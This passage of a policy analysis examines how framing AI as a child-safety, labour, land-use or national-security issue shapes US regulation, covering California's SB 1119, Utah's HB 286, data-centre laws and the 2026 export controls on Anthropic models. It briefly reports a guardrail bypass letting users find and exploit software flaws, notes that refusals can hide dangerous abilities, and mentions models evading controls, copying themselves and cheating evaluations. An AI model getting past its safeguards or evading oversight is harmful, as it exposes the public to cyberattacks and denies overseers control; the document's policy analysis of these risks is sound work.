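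| HB 286 (Utah) | Publish and follow plans for child safety and catastrophic risk | The plans must explain how developers use outside assessors | Died in March 2026 |

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was originally the most ambitious of the California bills. It would have required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children, with stricter rules for the riskiest, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, argued in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that companies should meet basic safety requirements before offering AI companions to minors. The version that reached Newsom instead would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conduct. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he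 thought it might amount to a total ban on minors using companions.

Audits had also been dropped from SB 243 that year after companies objected. They returned in 2026 in a ballot measure on chatbots, which OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed and then suspended after child-safety groups criticised both the text and the process. Legislators built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Padilla's office.

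The law combines both kinds of tool. For minors, companies must limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and most long-term memory, unless a parent changes the settings. A company that doesn't want to determine ages can apply the main protections to everyone. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, companies must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law defines companions broadly enough to include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

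Each company must have an outside auditor examine its compliance by January 2029, or before it first offers a companion, whichever is later. If a later change increases the risks to children, the company must have another audit before releasing it. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must certify the results under penalty of perjury. Business groups argued that audits are costly and that European rules had led to continuous audits. Legislators made some concessions. A June version would have required annual audits and sent the full reports to the attorney general, but under the final law the attorney general receives a summary and can ask for the full report only for cause.

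### Utah's attempt to join two kinds of risk

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, introduced HB 286, which combined child safety with frontier oversight. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have applied mainly to developers that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers would have had to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks, which the bill defined much as California's SB 53 does. They would also have needed a "child protection plan" if they ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

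Both plans would have had to explain how the developer assessed and reduced risks, used outside assessors and responded to incidents. The developer would have had to publish summaries before releasing a model or chatbot, and report safety incidents to Utah's AI policy office within 15 days. The public safety plan would also have covered the security of unreleased models and the developer's own internal use. The developer would have sent the office a report on the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months. A first violation could have cost $1 million and later ones $3 million each, but the bill gave nobody the power to stop a release.

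Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, presented it by telling Adam Raine's story (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). His press release (Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*) described risks to children and public safety and claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill. He also planned a separate bill on minors' use of chatbots, and told Deseret News (2026) that both bills arose because AI was already shaping children's lives.

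Opponents thought the child-safety language was a disguise. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in a partisan newsletter, called it "window dressing" for a copy of SB 53 and attributed the campaign to a network of donors and advocacy groups worried about AI risk. The article's claims about motives are hard to test, but its point about the thresholds is somewhat persuasive. Character.AI, whose chatbots feature in several of the families' lawsuits, had far less than $500 million in revenue, so the bill's child protection plan would not have applied to it. Some of Utah's AI policy experts worried instead that the proposals might hold back progress and conflict with the Trump administration.

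That conflict came on 12 February, when the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A writer defending HB 286 in Deseret News accused the White House of breaking its word, since officials had said that a December executive order against state AI laws would not be used to oppose child-safety rules. The writer called the bill a simple transparency measure and cited a poll in which more than 70% of Utah voters wanted AI companies held liable for serious harm. But liability is a different policy from the plans and reports that the bill mainly required.

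HB 286 died without a floor vote when the session ended. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists its last action as 6 March. That month the White House endorsed parental controls and protections against sexual and self-harm content for minors, so the White House seems to have judged HB 286 more by its duties on frontier developers than by the sponsor's emphasis on children. This counts against a strong version of the steering claim, in which the description alone determines how officials respond. A child-safety frame may still help frontier oversight, depending partly on the bargains legislators make over child safety and preemption.

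### Extending a child-safety audit to severe risks

Much of SB 1119's audit process could be reused for audits of severe AI risks, which would also need independent auditors, preserved records and ways to protect trade secrets, such as reviewing sensitive papers on the company's premises. But an auditor under SB 1119 mostly checks whether the company has adopted and followed the required policies, and has a right to see documents but not to examine the model itself. California's accountants told legislators that such work already falls within their profession. Their claim is reasonable for checking controls, but few accountants could test whether a model can break into a computer network.

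The testers would therefore have to include specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. They would need access to the model before release, including a version without its usual safeguards, because a refusal may hide a dangerous ability that someone else could unlock. Child safety testing still offers some useful experience, because testers have to hold long conversations to see whether a chatbot's protections weaken. People who want help with an attack can exploit the same weakness.

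An audit of severe risks would also need a different standard for passing. If a chatbot gave a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, a tester posing as a child could hold 3,000 conversations and still have about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A company can look for the remaining failures after release and correct them when the harms are ordinary, but a low average failure rate offers little protection when a capability could contribute to mass deaths, because an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. The audit would have to specify tasks that a model must not be able to complete, or safeguards that must hold if it can.

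SB 1119 also defines harm too narrowly for this purpose, as something a child suffers by using a companion. That definition would not cover an attack by a model on a hospital's network during an internal test, and the model may not be a companion at all. HB 286 is a better starting point because its duties depended on a model's computing power and covered internal use. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, so a law might also require an audit when early tests reveal a particular ability. The website incidents of October 2026 suggest that the audit would have to come before wide internal use.

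The attorney general would need stronger powers too. A summary that arrives up to 30 business days after the audit may be enough to show whether parental controls work, but the model could be in use by then. A regulator of severe risks would need the full results before release, and the power to order more tests and delay the model until the developer had fixed the problem. A recall, which the attorneys general suggested, would help only with models that a company still controls, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

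## Case evidence: labour policy and data-centre rules

When officials describe AI as a threat to jobs, the issue tends to go to labour departments, whose usual tools are advance notice of layoffs, retraining and rules on how employers treat their staff. Labour law mostly regulates the employers who use AI rather than its developers. California's new audits, by contrast, require companies that offer companion chatbots to open their records.

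### Layoff notices

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires larger employers to warn workers of mass layoffs. New York's version also covers smaller employers and requires 90 days' notice. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI on its WARN form, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and name the technology.

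About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reported. Taken at face value, this suggests that AI causes very few mass layoffs. If AI had contributed to layoffs at 2% of such companies, the chance that none of 160 would report it is about 4% (0.98^160).

But the answers are hard to trust. An employer gains nothing by ticking the box and may get bad publicity. The cause of job cuts can also be unclear, for example when a company buys AI software in a year of falling sales. And a company that simply stops replacing people who leave never has to file a notice.

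Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed a broader count in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025)). The quarterly reports would also cover unfilled positions, hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk. That would fill one gap in New York's data, though employers would still decide what caused each job loss.

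California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds information about AI to the state's layoff notices. It applies only when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This condition is stricter than New York's, so California may well record even fewer cases. The law also requires the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring, according to its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). The study could be more useful than the notices because researchers can compare companies that adopt AI with similar ones that don't.

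A government would learn about AI capabilities from these measures only after companies had put those capabilities to use. If many insurers reported replacing claims staff with the same product, officials would learn that it could do much of that work. They would learn nothing about an unreleased model, or about whether a released one could break into a network. None of the three measures gives a labour department authority over how a developer trains or tests a model.

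Hawley has co-sponsored a jobs bill that relies on the Labor Department, a frontier bill that relies on the Energy Department and a child-safety bill built on age checks. Because the same senator backed all three, a preference for one agency or tool cannot explain the differences between them, which supports the steering claim a little. However, the bills also address different harms, and a sensible legislator might choose different tools for them whatever the framing.

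### Retraining and taxes

For decades, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid for retraining and income support for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers qualified only if the Labor Department found that trade had "contributed importantly" to their layoffs. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. An AI version would need a similar finding about automation, and the empty automation boxes on New York's layoff notices suggest that employers will not volunteer the evidence. A retraining programme open to anyone who has lost a job would not need such a finding, but it would cost more.

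Tax proposals come in two main kinds. A "robot tax", which Senator Bernie Sanders has supported, would charge companies that replace workers with machines. The tax authority would have to decide what counts as replacement, which is as difficult for a tax as it is for layoff notices. The other kind would tax computing, or the tokens (pieces of text) that a model produces. Anthropic included such a tax in a list of policy ideas in 2025, along with assistance for displaced workers similar to that for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

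Of the labour proposals, a token tax would affect developers most directly, because they would have to report how much their models produced. Those figures could help a government estimate how much computing power each company has. But the tax per token would be the same whether the model was harmless or dangerous. The tax would also miss internal use unless legislators found a way to value it, and Anthropic's website incidents took place in tests and internal work. In Congress, the bill would go to the tax-writing committees, House Ways and Means and Senate Finance, rather than to those that handle technology.

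### The No Robo Bosses Act

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must check the decision against other relevant information. Employers must also notify workers and give them access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). These duties start on 1 July 2027.

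The law, SB 947, is narrower than the earlier SB 7, which also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 947 because of its compliance costs and potential penalties. For workers, the law's main weakness may be that a busy manager can approve whatever the software recommends after a quick look at the file.

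In the same month, Newsom signed two other labour-backed bills and vetoed a third. According to the union federation, the new laws stop the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human. The vetoed bill would have restricted the replacement of mental health workers, according to Lau and colleagues. All three bills were framed around AI as a threat to jobs, so that framing cannot explain why he rejected one of them.

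Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said the laws would help "ensure human control over this technology". Researchers who worry about frontier models use almost the same words, but they mean control over systems that might evade their developers. SB 947 gives a manager control over a dismissal. The employer must provide the data behind the decision if the worker asks for it, but nobody has to test the underlying model. The law's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, treated these as separate problems and in the same session also wrote a bill on outside evaluation of AI.

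### Electricity, water and land

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, involve a different set of institutions. AI becomes a matter for utility commissions when it is described as a burden on electricity bills, and for zoning boards and sometimes voters when it is described as a use of land.

By 13 November 2026, American voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists measures that vary widely in strength, including bans, limits on electricity demand, zoning referendums and advisory questions. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a citywide ban that supporters presented as a way to protect air, water, health and utility rates (Fox Business,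 *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected independent technical reviews and public hearings for large projects by 325 to 105, but the mayor objected to treating the result as a referendum on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Americans probably agree less than the national tally suggests, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

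On 21 September, Newsom signed seven laws regulating data centres across California. Data centres must pay their share of grid upgrades, disclose their expected water use and pay for the upgrades needed to supply that water. They also lose any blanket exemption from environmental review, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026).

Two of the laws, SB 886 and AB 2383, require the California Public Utilities Commission to create special electricity rates for data centres. The commission must identify the costs each data centre causes and keep them off other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a connection and expects to recover the money from a data centre over 15 years. If the centre closes after three years, it will have paid about $60 million, ignoring interest, and other customers might have to cover the remaining $240 million.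 To prevent this, the laws provide for charges on projects that leave early or use much less power than planned, as Pillsbury explains.

Newsom had vetoed the water-disclosure proposal in 2025, saying he needed to understand its effects better. Opposition to data centres then grew, and local governments across the state considered bans (KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*). The proposal was about water both times, so political pressure explains his change of mind better than framing does.

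The choice of institutions is better evidence that framing steers policy. Utility commissions and town voters became involved because of how the issue was framed, not because they sought out AI as ambitious committee chairs do. They mostly used familiar tools, though. Many states had already adopted special rates for very large electricity users, according to Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*. But a data centre's water use and a model's behaviour are different problems, so this case doesn't show what happens when the same danger is described differently.

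### When the rules slow development and when they move it

| Tool | Who decides | What the decision depends on | Likely effect on AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special electricity rate | Utility commission | Costs the data centre imposes on the grid | Higher costs, seldom enough to stop a project |
| Environmental review | Local governments, and courts if someone sues | Effects on air, water and climate | Delay, sometimes long |
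| Ban or size limit | Voters or councils | Location, floor area or electricity demand | Closes one town and leaves others open |
| Statewide permit pause | Governor and state agencies | Progress of the state's own review | Delays large new sites across the state |
| Vote on bonds | Voters | Whether a city should help to finance the project | Slower or more expensive financing |

Higher electricity rates will probably not stop a rich developer. A campus proposed for Janesville, Wisconsin, would need 800 megawatts and cost an estimated $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News. At full power it would use about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $70 million a year, which is less than 1% of the construction cost, and the chips would probably cost more than the buildings.

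Refusing land or permits is more serious, but a refusal by one town mostly moves the project elsewhere. Developers sometimes apply to connect the same data centre in several places, and the California laws require them to disclose those applications. Miller (2026), in *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*, reports that tech and business groups warned that the seven laws could discourage development in the state. If they do, much of that development may go to another state.

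Local votes can also come too late. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted roughly two to one to restrict future data centres (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). The city was already the planned site of a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle.

These rules could slow frontier development if many places adopted them at once, or if they held up a large site whose power would be hard to find elsewhere. New York came closer to this in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused some state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. The Calvert Cliffs case shows that environmental review can hold up an entire industry. Even then, a developer short of computing power could ration ordinary users' access before it cut back on training.

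A slowdown would give governments and safety researchers more time, but nobody would have examined a model. A utility commission can learn how much power a data centre uses without knowing what its computers are doing. Once the developer has paid the right share of grid costs, the commission has no reason to ask whether a model evades the controls placed on it. If the project moves instead, the developer can train the same model at the new site, possibly in a country with weaker oversight.

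Limits on electricity use are also a poor guide to which models matter. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, are due to decide on 15 December whether to ban data centres that need 25 megawatts or more. A centre just below that limit could run about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 in a little over five months, and newer chips would take less time. Yet the ban would cover a much larger centre that only stored photographs.

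Someone who fears frontier AI might support a data-centre ban by citing water use or noise, because a zoning board can act on those concerns. California similarly defended its nuclear moratorium with an economic argument, which the courts accepted. But a developer can address the stated objection, for example by installing a cooling system that uses less water, and the board may then have to approve the project.

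Supporters of these laws can reasonably reply that they never promised to control frontier models. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 886, described its purpose as "stopping Big Tech from sticking California families with the bill" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor’s Desk*). A family loses money when it pays for someone else's substation, and a worker wrongly dismissed by software needs a remedy, whether or not frontier models are dangerous. Local voters are also entitled to decide how their town uses its land and water. The disclosure rules may help frontier oversight too, since regulators inspecting large training runs will need to know where the largest data centres are.

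## Case evidence: defence and national security

Officials who treat AI as a matter of national security have much stronger powers than utility commissions or zoning boards. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used one of these powers, under an export law, and Anthropic took its two most advanced models off the market the same day.

### What each tool requires

The table applies the four questions from the October 2026 incidents to the main security tools.

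| Tool | Who acts | Legal condition | Remedy | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on a model | Commerce Department | An export of something the rules cover, and a security ground such as likely use by foreign military intelligence | No foreign access without a licence | Possible, but not for internal use by Americans |
| Export control on chips | Commerce Department | A chip above a performance limit, or a restricted buyer or use | No sale without a licence | Indirect: limits who can train large models |
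| Defense Production Act | President | A finding that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | Priority for government orders, demands for information | Can require reports on training; no clear power to stop a release |
| Procurement | Pentagon and other agencies | A contract, or a finding of supply-chain risk | Contract terms, exclusion from contracts | Only for companies that want government business |
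| Classified testing | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | The developer's consent | Test results and advice | Up to 30 days before wider release |
| Annual defence bill | Congress | Votes in both chambers and the president's signature | Whatever power Congress writes | Depends on the text |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that California later used in SB 53. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government can also use the Act against safety limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic lift restrictions on military uses of Claude.

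After Anthropic sought to keep conditions in a contract, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote that procurement power with sabotage by an adversary in mind, so it fits poorly with an American company's dispute over contract terms. The two sides have been fighting over the designation in court. The same national security frame can therefore lead officials to demand either more safeguards from a developer or fewer.

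Export controls are more forceful because they work even when a company wants nothing from the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a *deemed export*. Commerce usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also use an *is-informed letter* to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China.

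### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House spent weeks deciding how to respond. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but the industry and other White House officials resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft executive order would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones (Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026)).

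Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, reduced the period to 30 days. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive a model before the public does. The order told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to be covered.

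The weakness of a voluntary arrangement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, is that major developers could decline to take part. The administration soon showed that it had another option.

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' guardrails, according to public reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A user who bypassed the guardrails could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

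On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders had little chance of judging who was right, because the department had published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it.

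The Commerce Department restored access in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick then withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

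### Whether export law reached that far

The letter cited as grounds the 2018 Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown finds both uses unprecedented. When someone abroad sends a question to a model over the internet, the answer leaves the country but the software does not. Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The military-intelligence rule was also a poor match for a letter that covered every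 foreign person, including Canadians.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other models with the same abilities remained on sale. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said at a July hearing that "is informed" letters did not need an interagency review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but a court may never rule on the controls because they are no longer in force.

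This is some of the better evidence for the steering claim, because Commerce had not been seeking control over chatbots. It had said for years that it had no power over remote access, and in 2025 the same administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule on exports of model weights. When officials began to see a model as a cyber weapon, they turned to an institution and a tool they had previously kept away from American AI.

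However, officials seem to have worried about hacking first, then looked for a legal power that could stop it quickly, and only then described the problem in terms that fit that power. A method for getting past guardrails works as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese spy, but export law applies only when a foreigner is involved, so officials had to present the danger as one of foreign access.

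Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration was less frightened of the model than eager to punish Anthropic, with which it had been feuding. The supply-chain dispute makes this plausible, but revenge on Anthropic is a weaker explanation for the government's treatment of a second company two weeks later.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it instead previewed the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

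*The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare by Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes this as a "de facto" licensing system whose terms the public cannot see. Conner made the argument at length in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration sets the standards that models must meet, influences who gets them early and decides when companies may release them. No single step is a licence, but a developer that has watched Anthropic lose its best models will treat the administration's request as an instruction.

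A think tank on the right had reached the same conclusion earlier. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as "de facto involuntary" approval before release. Kessler gave some support to this view when he told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The order itself provides that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer limits only that section, and Lutnick's letter relied on export law. An earlier article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system that lacked plausible backing in a statute. Commerce avoided part of that problem by citing a statute, though one that offers doubtful support.

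Conner's label describes the pressure on developers better than it describes the procedure. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows what to prove and can usually appeal against a refusal. The AI developers had no published criteria or deadline, but no general rule forbade them to release a model without asking. Two cases in one month are also too little evidence to call something a system. If a large developer ignored the framework and suffered no consequences, that would count against Conner's label, but outsiders might not recognise such a case while the framework is secret.

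The White House has kept its AI evaluation framework secret for months. It finished the framework in August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Large companies got a preview while open-source developers were mostly left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, the government released 132 pages in September, which Marcus (2026) considered very partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

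In October, Conner could not answer some questions, including whether the framework stops American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters most to Britain, because its institute tests American models.

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and both dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name in 2025. The table compares what the institutes did before and after the change.

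| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025) |
| Earlier mandate | Test advanced models and study their risks, including effects on society | Develop science and guidance on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights |
| Later mandate | Serious risks with security implications, with a new team on criminal misuse and no focus on bias or free speech | Voluntary standards, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of rivals' models |
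| Staff | More than 30 technical staff in May 2024, more than 100 by the end of 2025 | Small throughout, and without a permanent leader in November 2026 |
| Earlier publications | Open-source testing software; joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | The same joint tests; draft guidance on preventing misuse |
| Later publications | Tests of whether models can copy themselves; research on alignment and political persuasion | Assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's; work on cheating in evaluations |

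In Britain the new name had a limited effect. The institute stayed in the science and technology department and kept growing. Five months after the change it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, which matters even when there is no adversary. Ministers changed the frame but kept the venue and most of the tools, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim that framing determines both.

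The American change was partly cosmetic at first. A draft press release in May 2025 gave the institute a different name, the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but largely the same responsibilities (Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025)). When Lutnick announced the final name, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, but a year later he cited national security to restrict two models.

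The centre's tasks did change. It now has to assess foreign systems for hidden back doors and guard against what it calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The second duty gives it a reason to soften findings that foreign regulators could use.

In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* mostly repeats the 2025 list, using the new term.

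A change in who supervises the centre may matter more than either name. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Trump also made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Securitisation theory would predict this shift towards the executive. But the shift followed the alarm over Mythos and came more than a year after officials removed "safety" from the centre's name.

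### Chips and the annual defence bill

Export controls on chips are older and legally much firmer than those on models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. One of the main tests multiplies how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Chips that score 4,800 or more are subject to the controls. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400.

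In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence. It relented that summer, and in December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores as high as the H100, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Officials on both sides of that decision cited national security, some because they wanted to deny China computing power and others because they wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips. The national security framing brought the matter to the Commerce Department but did not determine which policy the department should adopt.

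Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all.

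Congress was considering going further through the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach measures that might never get a vote alone. The armed services committees manage the bill, but leaders usually want the committees responsible for an added subject to agree to its inclusion. A sponsor therefore has a good reason to present an AI measure as a defence matter, but still has to satisfy members of other committees who may see it as a commercial one.

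A provision in one chamber's version of the defence bill can still be dropped from the final version. In 2025 the Senate's bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The final version left it out, but kept limits on American investment in Chinese technology, including AI. The president's position matters a great deal even when Congress acts through the defence bill. On 3 December 2026 The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before moving on stricter chip controls in the new bill.

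Chip controls could slow a foreign developer, but they do not require anyone to test a model. Supporters of frontier AI oversight would have to add it to the defence bill separately.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the NSA. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

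The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

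The NSA has previously tried to limit what researchers publish. In the late 1970s it worried about academic research on cryptography, and in 1981 a committee of scholars and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send it papers before publication. During the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software, until court challenges and pressure from industry led it to relax the controls. The First Amendment strongly protects research papers, so the agency would find it much harder to forbid publication than to ask for restraint.

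A request is quick because it doesn't have to meet any legal condition, but the companies can refuse it. The NSA also has mixed interests, because a weakness that nobody else knows about can help it read foreign messages. Banks and hospitals that rely on the same code would want the weakness fixed. An agency without an intelligence mission might still advise delay, but it would have less reason to want the weakness left open.

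### The price of speed

The June letter took effect faster than any other measure against a frontier model in the United States. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, a consumer-protection case would have been far too slow. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

But a strong measure can do harm if it targets the wrong part of a problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* argues that policymakers should first ask where a risk lies. Here the risk lay in what some users could do after getting past the guardrails, but the remedy took the models away from everyone, including people who used them to find and repair flaws. The four House members raised this concern in their letter.

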